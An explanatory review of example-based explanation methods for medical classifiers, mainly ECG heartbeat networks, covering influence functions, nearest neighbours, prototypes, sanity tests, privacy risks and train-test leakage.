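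Some of these cases appear because the model makes large errors on them, and they have little to do with the patient. Garima and colleagues found that misclassified training cases were influential for many predictions, and removed them from some of their lists to make the pattern clearer. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) also mentions that outliers with very large gradients can get exaggerated scores.

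A common remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, which turns the dot product into a cosine. This measure did best in Hanawa and colleagues' similarity tests. But for a logistic output layer, the size of the error cancels out, so the close neighbour scores 1 and the less similar beat 0.5, the same as their similarities. Labels still determine whether a case counts for or against the output, but the ranking no longer reflects how much the network had to learn from each beat. The error cancels less completely with gradients from the whole network.

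Defenders of influence methods can reply that a training case may matter without obviously resembling the case being explained. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern. They then took examples that only the first model got right and checked whether influence methods pointed to the removed sentences.

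On average, the methods favoured those sentences, but the results varied widely. For one pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained it, while for reflexives such as "himself" the best figure was 30%. Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The plain gradient comparison was the weakest of the three methods, and K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian, was the most consistent. For reflexives, resemblance was a better guide than any of the three, since an ordinary word-matching search found the reflexive sentences every time.

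The same design would work for heartbeats. Researchers could train an ECG network with and without the beats from one type of recorder, then check whether influence methods find those beats when the recorder affects a prediction. A physician looking at a single strange case can't run this check, so can't tell whether the case is indirect evidence or an error in the estimate. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) tests its rankings by removing the highest-ranked cases to see how far the prediction changes, and by planting corrupted examples and checking whether the method finds them. A hospital could run the removal test on its own network, but only for a few patients, because each one would need a new training run.

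## Which kinds of model allow the method

A hospital can show a similar patient beside the output of any model, as long as it has stored recordings and a way to measure the distance between them. People who want similar cases only to help a clinician judge a prediction can therefore use the method with any model. People who hold the other three views expect the cases to reveal something about the model. They need access to some part of the model or its training, which many models don't provide.

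In this table, "exact" means that the cases and their weights reproduce the output.

| Model and explanation | What the software needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour classifier: the cases that voted | Stored training cases and the distance | Exact |
| Forest: weights from shared leaves | The cases each tree trained on, and the leaf each one reached | Exact if the weights match the way the trees vote |
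| Prototype network: points per prototype | The prototypes' numbers, the class connections, and recordings to display | Exact from the similarities onwards |
| Ordinary network: neighbours in a hidden layer | A readable hidden layer and stored cases | Resemblance, by the network's own standard |
| Ordinary network: representer points | The last hidden layer, and training that met special conditions | Exact for the last layer only |
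| Model with gradients: influence | Gradients, labelled training cases, and sometimes a record of the training run | Approximate |
| Closed model: neighbours weighted by local importance | Scores for altered inputs, and stored cases | Resemblance, by an approximation of the model |

Anyone who has a copy of the model can usually read its hidden layers. *ExECG* (Jang and Jo, 2026) presents a toolkit for ECG models that returns the activations and gradients of any layer the user names. The toolkit has no method for finding similar cases, but a hospital could add one by storing the activations of past recordings.

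The forest row depends on how the trees vote. *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions* (Boström, 2023) uses forests in which each tree returns the proportions of the labels in its leaf instead of the majority label. The weighted cases then reproduce the output even when leaves hold mixed labels. In the earlier example of mixed leaves, the majority votes gave normal but the weights favoured ventricular. Such a forest would give ventricular a probability of 5/9, which equals the total weight of the ventricular cases.

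### Changing the model to suit the explanation

Replacing an ordinary network's output layer can turn it into a voting model. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) keep a trained network's hidden layers and label each input by a vote among the training cases nearest to it in one of those layers. They tested this on images. For photographs of animals and vehicles, the vote was about as accurate as the original network with layer 16 or 19, but much less accurate with layer 15.

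The voting cases explain the new classifier exactly, but not the original network, which may label the same photograph differently. Equal accuracy doesn't rule this out, because two models that are each wrong on 10% of cases can disagree on as many as 20%.

*Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) avoids the mismatch by training a network from the start to output a weighted sum over its training cases. The closest few cases are often enough to explain the label. For example, if ventricular beats among them hold 60% of the total weight, the remaining beats can't change the label. Always showing a fixed number of the closest cases only approximates the explanation.

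Exact explanations can also be far too long. In Boström's tests on 4,200 chemical compounds, a forest of 100 trees used about 570 training cases for an average yes-or-no prediction. With 1,500 trees, it used about 2,050 and was hardly any more accurate. Boström shortens the explanations by using only the cases with the largest weights to make the prediction. This often preserved accuracy, but it can change individual outputs. In the earlier three-tree example, where a normal beat had the largest weight, using only the top two cases would change the output from ventricular to normal.

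A hospital still choosing a model can compare these designs with the alternatives, but one that already uses a network would have to test the altered version as a new model.

### Formulas and ensembles

Some clinical models have no training cases to show. Bazett's formula, for example, adjusts the QT interval (roughly the time the ventricles take to contract and recover) for heart rate:

QTc = QT / √RR

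The corrected QT is the QT interval divided by the square root of RR, the gap between heartbeats in seconds. A patient with a QT of 0.40 seconds and an RR of 0.64 seconds has a corrected value of 0.50, as does a patient with a QT of 0.50 seconds and an RR of one second, though their traces look different. The formula fully explains both results. The outcomes of past patients with the same value could show a doctor what tends to happen next, but the calculation doesn't use those patients' records.

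The same applies to a bedside score that adds points for fast breathing or low blood pressure, if a committee chose the points. If researchers fitted the points to patient data, those patients are training cases, and we can ask how they influenced the score if their records still exist.

Each model in an ensemble may have its own representation and its own neighbours. If the ensemble averages models that all output weighted votes of training cases, averaging the weights gives an exact explanation. For example, a beat with a weight of 1/5 in a nearest-neighbour vote and 1/10 in a forest has a weight of 3/20 in the average of the two. Adding an ordinary network as a third equal member would leave a third of the output without such weights. Software could join the hidden values of several networks into one list and compare cases using that list, but the network with the largest values would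 dominate the distance, even if it contributed little to the output.

### Closed models

A company may let a hospital submit a recording and receive only a score. Without access to the model's gradients or hidden layers, the hospital cannot find similar training cases by influence or by the network's own representation.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of attacks that exploit explanations, that "black box" is too vague a description of such a service. Some interfaces hide the model's weights but return gradients, and for a linear model a single gradient reveals all the feature weights. A hospital therefore needs to know exactly what the interface returns.

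Nugent and Cunningham's method of weighting neighbours still works, because it needs only the original training data and the model's scores for altered copies of the patient's data. Each copy differs from the original in one value, and the program fits a weighted sum to the scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the patient.

One test of the method used a network that predicts blood alcohol. For a man of 79 kg who drank 9.9 units in 200 minutes, the network predicted a level of 26. The search found a man of 70 kg who drank 9.6 units in 270 minutes and had a level of 21. The program added a short text, based on the fitted sum, attributing his lower level to the longer drinking time and the smaller amount.

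The retrieved man is real, but the search chose him using weights from the fitted sum, which only approximates the network near one patient. Nugent and Cunningham's own sketch of blood alcohol over time shows how this can go wrong. The level rises, peaks and then falls. At the peak the slope is zero, so the search gives time almost no weight, and someone measured hours later could appear to be a perfect match even though the network's prediction depends heavily on time.

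Altering one value at a time can also miss the effects of combinations. If a model raises an alarm only when heart rate is high and blood pressure is low, then for a patient with neither, changing just one of the two values has no effect. Both therefore get a weight of zero, although they are the only values the model uses.

Changing one of the nearly 190 measurements in a heartbeat produces a spike that no heart would make, so it would be more sensible to alter whole waves, or features such as the width of a beat. The interface must also return scores, because most small changes would not alter the label.

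### When the training cases are missing or private

If the training data is deleted, a nearest-neighbour classifier stops working, but the other families can still classify. A forest's leaves keep their labels (a proximity forest must also keep its exemplars), but nobody can tell which patients contributed to a vote. A prototype network classifies using its stored lists of numbers, but it has no recordings to show. An ordinary network works as before, but nobody can find its neighbours or influential cases unless someone saved the necessary numbers.

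Another set of patients can stand in for the missing ones. *ExMatchina*, the library for finding neighbours in a convolutional network, accepts any set of examples the user supplies. Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, make this freedom a central feature of their method, SimplEx. A doctor could, for instance, choose patients they know. SimplEx finds the mixture of those patients' hidden numbers that comes closest to the new patient's:

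h ≈ w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here each h with a number is the full list for one reference patient. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose the network's last hidden layer has two numbers and its score is 1 + 4 × the first number + the second:

| Patient | Hidden numbers | Score | Weight in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference A | (1, 0) | 5 | 0.6 |
| Reference B | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.3 |
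| Reference C | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.1 |
| New patient | (0.6, 0.3) | 3.7 | |

The mixture matches the new patient's hidden numbers exactly, and the same mixture of the reference scores gives 3.7. This works because the model computes the score as a weighted sum of the hidden numbers, which the method requires. A patient with hidden numbers (2, 0) is outside the range of these references. The closest mixture is reference A alone, at a distance of 1. SimplEx uses that distance to flag patients the chosen cases can't explain.

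A good match shows how the network places the new patient among the reference patients. It reveals nothing about training, since the network may not have been trained on any of them. Crabbé and colleagues also note that a mixture of different patients might reproduce the score equally well.

In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without sharing their records, so a doctor at one hospital can't look up training cases at another. Latorre, Petrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Case-based Interpretability for Medical Federated Learning*, trained a separate image generator on each of three chest X-ray collections, which stood in for hospitals. For each new X-ray, they displayed the three synthetic images from each generator that were closest to it in the shared model's hidden layer. For all five X-rays they tried, ranking images by this distance agreed better with a radiologist's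 ranking than ranking them by visual structure did.

The images were realistic enough that the radiologist didn't realise they were synthetic. But synthetic patients have no later diagnosis or outcome to check, and the classifier wasn't trained on them. Latorre and colleagues add that someone still has to ensure the generated images don't reveal real patients' identities.

### Pretrained ECG and EEG models

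With a pretrained model, the cases shown usually come from a different dataset than the one used for most of its training. In the frozen version of Song and colleagues' ProtoSSL, for example, the displayed ECG comes from the smaller labelled dataset, so it had no effect on the feature extractor. It only supplied the values for a prototype and helped set the weights of the last layer.

The display can therefore support the claim that the model compared the new patient with this ECG using features learned in pretraining, but it can't show which recordings the model learned those features from. Fine-tuning reduces this limitation because the labelled ECGs then adjust the feature extractor too. An influence analysis of the labelled set would still leave out the effect of pretraining.

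A very small labelled set may also make the evidence look broader than it is. In some of the smaller sets that Song and colleagues used, many labels occurred only once, so all 14 prototypes for such a label must come from the same recording.

Pretraining also affects what counts as similar. ProtoSSL learns to give matching scores to different ECGs from one person, so two recordings may be close partly because the patients have similar anatomy, whether or not they have the same disease. A researcher could test for this by measuring how often a patient's own earlier ECGs rank ahead of other people's with the same diagnosis.

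The EEG model ProtoPMed-EEG displays cases that are closer to the network's training data, because its feature extractor was trained on EEGs from the same project as its prototypes.

### What counts as a case in a patient series

Software usually has to reshape patient records before it can compare them, and this can create similarities that are not in the original measurements. Blood tests, for example, are taken at irregular times. Suppose one patient's potassium level is 4.0 at 8:00 and 6.0 at 20:00. A program that draws a straight line between the two results fills in 5.0 at 14:00. If another patient has the same two results and a measured 5.0 at 14:00, the distance between the two patients' records is zero, although the first patient's level at 14:00 was never measured. The display should mark which values were measured.

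Records of unequal length cause a similar problem. Dynamic time warping can compare them directly, but many networks need inputs of a fixed length, so records are cut or padded to fit. When beats are prepared by Kachuee and colleagues' method, a beat at a heart rate of 60 beats a minute has 150 measurements followed by nearly 40 zeros, while one at 100 beats a minute has 90 measurements and nearly 100 zeros. Two beats can therefore appear similar partly because the patients had the same heart rate.

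Window length limits what a similar case can show. *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (Wang, Khatibi and colleagues, 2025) converts ECGs recorded at 128 to 1,000 measurements a second to a common rate of 250, then cuts them into eight-second windows. A match between two such windows can't reveal that one patient's rhythm changes every few minutes. Overlapping windows from one person can also fill the whole list of similar cases. Showing only one window per patient gives more variety, but it hides some of the votes if the model predicts by a vote among windows.

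The method also applies to models that output forecasts or other numbers. Jang and Jo, for example, include a network that estimates potassium from an ECG. In a forest that predicts numbers, the output is the weighted average of the training cases' values. If three cases have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and potassium levels of 5.0, 4.0 and 6.0, the prediction is 4.9.

An average can hide disagreement between cases. If two patients are weighted equally, and one's blood pressure later fell to 50 while the other's rose to 90, the forecast is 70, which matches neither outcome. Showing the separate outcomes would be more useful here than showing the forecast alone.

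### Showing one patient's record to explain another's

Showing a similar case exposes the data of someone who isn't part of the consultation. Removing the name doesn't make an ECG anonymous, because the shape of the trace can identify a person. In *REAN*, Ki, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a network that picked the right person out of 186 with 96% accuracy, using other recordings of the same people. Wang and colleagues reached 85% accuracy even when the attacker didn't know whether the person they were looking for was in the public data. Both studies include the MIT-BIH recordings used in the ECG interface.

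Displaying training cases can also confirm that a particular person's record was in the training data, which may itself reveal a diagnosis. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested this by entering each training record as if it were a new patient and checking whether it appeared among the five most influential cases. Almost two thirds of the hospital patients' records did. All the children under ten, who made up only 0.2% of the data, were exposed.

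Nearest neighbours reveal even more in this test. A stored recording is at distance zero from itself, so it ranks first unless another is equally close. An attacker could then enter each displayed beat as a new query to retrieve more of the collection, as Shokri and colleagues did with influential cases.

Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. Limiting the number of queries slows an attacker who uses the interface, but doesn't protect a report that a patient has already shared or that was stolen. A display that shows only public recordings adds little risk, though those recordings may not come from the model's training set.

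A hospital can also alter the cases before showing them. *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) requires an altered case to be intelligible, protect privacy and still serve as evidence for the explanation. Ki and colleagues come close to meeting these requirements for ECGs. Their network makes small changes to the trace that reduce identification from 96% to zero, while a separate network detects arrhythmias as well as before.

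It is less certain that a physician would read the altered trace in the same way. Ki and colleagues find that most of the information identifying a patient is in the shape of the QRS complex, the tall central wave, which physicians also use to judge the breadth of a ventricular beat. The hospital would also have to run the altered trace through the model again, because it is no longer the one the model was trained on, and changes too small to notice may still make its hidden-layer representation less similar to the new patient's.

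## Whether the neighbours depend on the model and agree with its output

Training beats shown as an explanation can look convincing even if they are barely related to the network. The software may rank beats in a way that would give the same list for any network, or the nearest beat may have a different label from the one the network returned. Hanawa and colleagues test for both faults. They use one test that Adebayo and colleagues designed in 2018 for methods that highlight parts of the input, and add two of their own. They call all three minimal requirements. A similarity measure that fails any of them is unsuitable, but passing them doesn't prove that the explanation is right.

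### Three minimal tests

The model randomization test compares two networks of the same design, one trained and one with random starting weights. For each new input, the software ranks all the training cases by similarity, once with each network. The networks compute their outputs differently, so the rankings should differ too. Hanawa and colleagues measure the similarity of the rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

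The identical class test uses only the trained network. It checks whether the most similar training case has the label that the network predicted.

For the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merge the original classes into two new ones and train a network on the merged labels. They then check whether the most similar training case comes from the same original class as the input. If cats and frogs are both in class A, the most similar training case for a cat should be another cat.

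The tests used images, text and tables, but not physiological signals. The class and subclass columns show the average share of inputs that passed.

| Measure of similarity | Randomization test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between raw inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean distance in the last hidden layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Euclidean distance in all hidden layers together | Failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
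| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |

Distance between raw inputs must fail the randomization test because it doesn't use the network. Distance in the last hidden layer, which the ECG interface uses, passes. Distance in all the hidden layers joined together fails because the rankings from the trained and random networks can be very similar, with a correlation of 0.79 for handwritten digits.

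The last hidden layer is much better than the raw input at finding cases of the same class, but hardly better at finding cases of the same subclass. The table's averages for raw inputs include simple models without hidden layers. On the seven networks alone, the class score rises from 0.59 with raw distance to 0.88 with the last hidden layer, while the subclass score rises only from 0.61 to 0.63. This makes sense because training rewards that layer for separating the classes, not for distinguishing types within a class. Heartbeat data would suit a subclass test well, because the "ventricular ectopic" class combines several types of beat that the original annotations distinguish.

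The class score also depends heavily on the network. On one set of photographs, last-layer distance scored 0.75 with a small network that was 72% accurate, and 1.00 with a larger one that was 89% accurate. Hanawa and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which all ten nearest cases must have the predicted label, and the scores were 0.30 with the small network and 0.98 with the larger one. With the same similarity measure, a display of several neighbours could therefore look very inconsistent for one network and almost perfectly consistent for the other.

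### What a pass is worth

An explanation that stays the same whatever the model does can't be faithful to any particular model, but depending on the model isn't enough to make an explanation faithful. Suppose a program uses only the network's predicted label. It lists the training beats with that label first, from nearest to farthest by raw distance, and then lists the other beats in the same way. If six training beats, from nearest to farthest, are V1, N1, V2, N2, V3 and N3, where V means ventricular and N normal, the program lists V1, V2, V3, N1, N2, N3 when the network predicts ventricular and N1, N2, N3, V1, V2, V3 when it predicts normal. The list changes with the network's output but contains no information about how the network reached it.

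| Network's label for the new beat | The program's ranking |
|---|---|
| Ventricular | V1, V2, V3, N1, N2, N3 |
| Normal | N1, N2, N3, V1, V2, V3 |

The correlation between these two rankings is −0.54. If the trained and random networks give the same label to half of the test beats, the correlation is 1 for those beats and the average over all test beats is 0.23. Hanawa and colleagues counted last-layer distance as passing even though its correlation reached 0.62 in one of their tables, so this program would probably pass too. It would also get the maximum score of 1 on the class test, though its choice of beats shows nothing about how the network reached the label.

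A high correlation doesn't always mean the explanation is at fault. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) points out that a randomized model may still make meaningful predictions. A more demanding comparison would train the second network on shuffled labels. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that researchers have reported this test only for methods that highlight features, but that it could extend to examples. If a heartbeat's neighbours stayed the same when the labels were shuffled, they would probably reflect the shapes of the beats rather than anything the network had learned about diagnosis.

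The class test measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Hanawa and colleagues justify it by arguing that users may start to ignore a good model if it seems to label a picture a cat because the picture resembles a dog. But an accurate explanation can fail the test, because the nearest neighbour of a borderline beat may have the other label.

The cosine of gradients has an advantage here because each gradient depends on the case's label. With a two-class logistic output layer, if a training case has the other label, its score is the negative of its similarity to the new case. In many networks the hidden-layer values can't be negative, so the similarity can't be either, and no case with the other label can rank above a case with the predicted label. The near-perfect class score is therefore weak evidence that this measure captures the network's reasoning. The subclass score is stronger evidence,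 because Hanawa and colleagues found that the label-dependent part of the gradient was no better than chance at finding the right subclass.

Influence functions do badly because they favour cases with very large gradients. Hanawa and colleagues saw the same few training images come up for many inputs, whatever their class. That is a serious defect in a search for similar cases, but not necessarily in a search for cases that shaped the model. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) combines the class and subclass tests with another in which some training cases have deliberately wrong labels, and a good method should find them. On handwritten digits, the order of the methods reverses:

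| Method | Same class | Same subclass | Finding wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.979 | 0.975 | 0.030 |
| Influence function | 0.107 | 0.096 | 0.991 |
| Random ranking | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 |

On photographs, the same influence method scored 0.835 on the class test, so even its failure there depends on the model and data.

Other evaluations score examples by their similarity to the new case. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) defines an explanation's relevance as the average of this similarity across its examples, under a measure suited to the subject. A program that retrieves the nearest cases under that measure gets the highest possible score without using the model.

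Anyone who runs the class test on heartbeats should report each class separately, because almost nine in ten beats in the interface's data are normal. If the network's predictions follow the same proportions, a training beat picked at random will have the predicted label about 80% of the time. With ten equally common classes, the figure would be only 10%. A class score of 0.88 would therefore be much less impressive for these beats than it was in Hanawa and colleagues' tests.

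### When the vote replaces the network

One way to make the cases agree with the output is to derive the output from them. Dong and colleagues do this by taking a vote among the nearest training images in one of a network's 20 convolutional layers. They recommend using ten images to balance accuracy with a short explanation, though the number made little difference.

The choice of layer mattered much more. For a picture of a blue car, early layers retrieved images with similar colours, middle layers retrieved cars with a similar front, and the deepest layers retrieved some vehicles that looked quite different. Each set exactly explains the vote in its own layer, but they can't all be the explanation of the network's single output.

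In several tests, the neighbours' vote was more accurate than the network, so the two are different classifiers. When the vote is right and the network is wrong, the neighbours explain a label that the network didn't give.

Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, acknowledge this substitution outright. They fit simple classifiers, including a nearest-neighbour vote, to the hidden numbers of language models, and say that the cases explain the simple classifier and not the original model. Their results show how similar accuracy can hide disagreement. For one model that detects toxic statements, replacing the output layer with a vote had these effects:

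| | Original network | Neighbour vote |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.8% | 83.7% |
| Share of toxic statements found | 73.9% | 68.3% |
| Share of "toxic" labels that were correct | 70.5% | 75.5% |

These figures imply that about 30% of the test statements are toxic. The vote finds 5.6 percentage points fewer of them, which lowers its overall accuracy by 1.7 points. Its overall accuracy is still almost a point higher than the other classifier's, so it must gain about 2.7 points from the harmless statements. The two classifiers therefore disagree on at least 4% of all statements.

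Suresh and colleagues also used the neighbours' majority label as the prediction, instead of the network's output, in their trial of the ECG interface. A comparison screen without neighbours showed the network's most probable label, so the two screens could have shown different predictions for the same beat. The network's 98.3% accuracy doesn't necessarily apply to the majority vote.

A vote among the neighbours that is as accurate as the network could still disagree with it on up to 3.4% of all beats and up to 59% of supraventricular beats.

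A hospital could measure the disagreement by running the test beats through both classifiers and comparing the labels class by class. The display could then warn the physician when the labels differ. Su and colleagues suggest that, if a display has room for only some of the voting cases, it may be more intuitive to show cases whose majority agrees with the prediction. However, this could hide a close vote.

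### Removing cases and retraining

A stronger test than any of these is to remove the cases in the explanation, retrain the model and see whether its output changes. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) looks for the smallest set of training cases whose removal would have changed a given predicted label. Someone who disputes that label could then examine those cases and argue for overturning it if they are mislabelled or irrelevant.

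Su and colleagues apply this idea to their simple classifiers. For the neighbour vote, they remove the nearest cases that support the prediction until the label changes. The label changed for every test input, after a median of 211 removals for toxic statements and 77.5 for a task about how pairs of sentences relate. This is expected, since removing enough cases with one label must eventually let another label win. The number removed is more informative because it shows how little a single neighbour may matter.

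Yang and colleagues' method, applied to logistic regression on the same hidden numbers, worked for only about 27% of the toxic-language inputs and almost never for the sentence pairs. But neither experiment retrained the network's hidden layers, which had already learned from the removed cases. The neighbour vote's success therefore shows that its cases control the vote, but not that they shaped the network.

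*Datamodels* (2022) estimates what would happen if researchers retrained whole image networks without certain training images. For about half of the test images, removing at most 250 specific images from the training set of 50,000 would be enough to cause a mistake. For a fifth of them, removing 40 would be enough. A short list of training cases can therefore sometimes account for a prediction, but those cases need not be the nearest neighbours.

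Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, test whether different methods find the right cases. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw 100 random halves of the training set, and train five networks on each half.
2. For a new input, average the outputs of the five networks trained on the same half.
3. Predict each average by adding up the scores that the method gives to the training cases in that half.
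4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual averages across the 100 halves.

A method does well if its scores are higher for the halves of the training data that make the network more confident in the correct label. Park and colleagues ran this test on image and text models. Similarity between hidden representations often produced convincing examples, but it couldn't meaningfully predict how the outputs would change. Agreement between gradients had the same problem. Their own method, TRAK, estimates influence from compressed gradients and did far better.

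This result is the best evidence against treating neighbours in a hidden layer as the cases that caused a prediction. The similarity of two patients in the last hidden layer passes the randomization test, so it depends on the model, but that doesn't mean one patient's record caused the other's diagnosis. The result is weaker evidence against the view that neighbours show how the trained network compares patients, because that view doesn't depend on what would happen after retraining.

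The retraining test also does not establish that an explanation depends on the particular network being explained. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) computes TRAK scores using networks with random weights and finds that the scores are still informative, so scores can partly predict the effects of training data without using anything a trained network has learned. Someone who wants to explain the network in use at a hospital therefore needs to check both that the explanation predicts the effects of retraining and that it depends on that network.

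For heartbeats, researchers could test directly whether the output for a beat depends on its 50 neighbours by removing them, retraining the network and comparing the new output with the old one. In a separate run, they should remove 50 random beats with the same labels, to see whether the neighbours matter more than other beats of their class. The output may also change by chance, so they would need to repeat each run from several random starts, as *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) does for random subsets.

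Even a well-run removal experiment could find no effect because similar beats remain in the training data. *Integrated Influence* (2025) raises this objection to leaving out one case at a time. Removing 50 beats doesn't solve the problem if the same patient contributed 2,000. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) removes every image of one animal, refits a simple classifier on the network's representation and measures the change in AUROC. A heartbeat study could similarly remove one patient at a time, but it would have to retrain the whole network to account for that patient's effect on the hidden layers.

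### Changing the signal and predicting the result

Someone who claims only that neighbours show how a trained network compares patients should be able to predict from those neighbours how a change to the beat would affect the output, with the network's weights fixed. Retraining is the wrong test of that claim.

The editor in the ECG interface lets physicians try this. Suresh and colleagues' trial had 14 participants, including three medical students, and ten of the 14 used the editor to test guesses about the model. One thought that a beat had mostly ventricular neighbours because it was narrow, and predicted that stretching it would increase the number of normal neighbours. The prediction was correct, and the participant became more confident in the model.

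This success is weaker evidence than it seems. Ventricular beats are typically broad, as another participant noted, so the medical reasoning behind the prediction was backwards, even though the prediction came true. The network may have learned something unexpected about ventricular beats. But normal beats dominate the training data, and participants found that edits meant to make a beat look abnormal sometimes produced more normal neighbours instead. A guess that an edited beat will move towards "normal" may therefore often be right even when the reasoning behind it is wrong.

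The editor also shows a new set of neighbours and their majority label, so it tests the neighbours' vote and not the network's output layer. A better experiment would show the output layer's probabilities before and after each edit, include edits towards every class, and count how often participants predicted the change correctly. It would also need a second group who saw the beat and the network's label but no neighbours, since a cardiologist may be able to guess the effect of broadening a beat from medical knowledge alone.

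## Whether a similar case shows which part of the signal mattered

Two heartbeats can share several features at once, such as a broad QRS complex, a fast rate, tall waves or noise from the same recorder. When the ECG interface shows such a pair, the network may have relied on any of these features, and the display doesn't show which.

Suppose the network labels a new beat ventricular and its nearest training beat is also ventricular. Both beats have a broad QRS complex. They were also both recorded at a fast heart rate, so in Kachuee and colleagues' format their traces are short and end in a long run of zeros. The network may rely on the broad complex, or it may link the long run of zeros with the ventricular label. The table uses a simple rule for each possibility. Under the first rule, a beat is ventricular if its QRS complex lasts more than 120 milliseconds, and under the second, if its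 trace has fewer than 110 measurements before the zeros.

| Beat | QRS width | Measurements before the zeros | Width rule | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New beat | 140 ms | 90 | Ventricular | Ventricular |
| Nearest training beat | 145 ms | 92 | Ventricular | Ventricular |
| New beat with a narrower QRS | 80 ms | 90 | Normal | Ventricular |
| New beat at a slower rate | 140 ms | 150 | Ventricular | Normal |

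The training beat fits both accounts, and more beats like it would too. The beat with the narrower QRS distinguishes them, because only the width rule changes its label. The slower beat is also worth testing, since the network may use both features. Each edit will change the label to normal if the network requires both features, but neither edit will if either feature is enough on its own.

Stretching a whole trace in the interface's editor changes both the width of the QRS complex and the apparent heart rate, so a user who wants to test width alone would need to stretch only the complex.

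### One person, one device

Beats from the same person tend to be alike in almost every respect. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) gives an example from a condition in which an extra pathway carries the heart's signal to the ventricles early. This slurs the start of the QRS complex, producing what is called a delta wave. The delta wave is so stable in each patient that two of their recordings can be nearly identical in the region a detector uses. A match between them could therefore reflect the disease or the person.

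ECGBench's *St Petersburg INCART 12-Lead Arrhythmia Database* reports that 3,166 of the collection's 3,174 beats with right bundle branch block, a delay in the signal to the right ventricle, come from one patient. In these data, resembling a beat with this condition is therefore almost the same as resembling this patient. To separate the two, researchers would need beats from other people with the condition, and the collection has only eight such beats.

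Equipment can be just as hard to separate from diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (2025) reports that only four of the MIT-BIH recordings contain paced beats, which are triggered by a pacemaker. Two paced beats may be close because both contain the pacemaker's electrical spike or because both come from the same recording.

Preprocessing can also make beats look more alike than they were. Kachuee and colleagues rescale each ten-second window to run from zero to one. A 0.3 millivolt T wave in a window spanning one millivolt therefore ends up the same height as a 0.6 millivolt T wave in a window spanning two.

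Errors in finding the R peak also matter. In *DeepArrhythmia*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) present a system that labels every beat in ten seconds of ECG. When they moved detected peaks by 6 to 30 measurements, the F1 score for the affected supraventricular beats fell by 0.256. A network might treat two beats as similar only because the software misplaced their R peaks in the same way.

### Beats from one patient in training and test data

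Researchers can split heartbeat data into training and test sets by beat, choosing test beats at random, or by person, keeping all of each person's beats in the same set. *ECG Heartbeat classification using deep transfer learning with Convolutional Neural Network* (2022) calls the first split intra-patient and the second inter-patient, and warns that intra-patient splits can give unreliable results.

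Accounts differ on how the preprocessed MIT-BIH data behind the interface were split into training and test beats. *ECG beat classification using machine learning and pre-trained convolutional neural networks* (2022) states that the test beats come from different people than the training beats. Kachuee and colleagues say only that they did not train their network on the test beats. The class counts strongly suggest that the data were split by beat rather than by person. The training counts below come from *Hybrid Quantum-inspired Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Privacy-Aware Federated Biosignal Learning* (2026), and the test counts come from the 2022 paper.

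| Class | Training beats | Test beats | Test share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 72,471 | 18,118 | 20.0% |
| Supraventricular ectopic | 2,223 | 556 | 20.0% |
| Ventricular ectopic | 5,788 | 1,448 | 20.0% |
| Fusion | 641 | 162 | 20.2% |
| Unknown | 6,431 | 1,608 | 20.0% |

A split by person would be very unlikely to divide every class 80 to 20, because some classes come mainly from a few people. For example, most beats in the "unknown" class are paced and come from four recordings with about 2,000 such beats each. A split by person would have to put each recording entirely in the training or test data, so the test share of this class would be close to zero, a quarter or a half, not 20%. Many people therefore almost certainly have beats in both the training and test data.

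Kachuee and colleagues tested on 4,079 beats, about 819 per class, from data they had balanced by adding altered copies of beats. The test set probably included some of these copies, because the table lists only 803 fusion beats in total and some of those must have gone into training. If they made the copies before dividing the data, some test beats were near-duplicates of training beats.

*A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* points out that when one patient's beats are in both the training and test data, a model can memorise that patient's characteristics, which inflates its test results. Li and colleagues split the MIT-BIH data by person. Their system detected 32.0% of supraventricular beats and 3.9% of fusion beats, and a convolutional network they tested for comparison detected 9.5% and 8.5%. The interface's network detects about 70% of each. Part of the gap may come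 from differences between the models, but the interface's network could do much worse on new patients.

The split also means that all 50 neighbours of a test beat could come from the same person as the beat itself. A new hospital patient has no beats in the training data, so their neighbours will probably be less similar. The physicians in the interface's trial saw only test beats, so the display may have worked better for them than it would with new patients.

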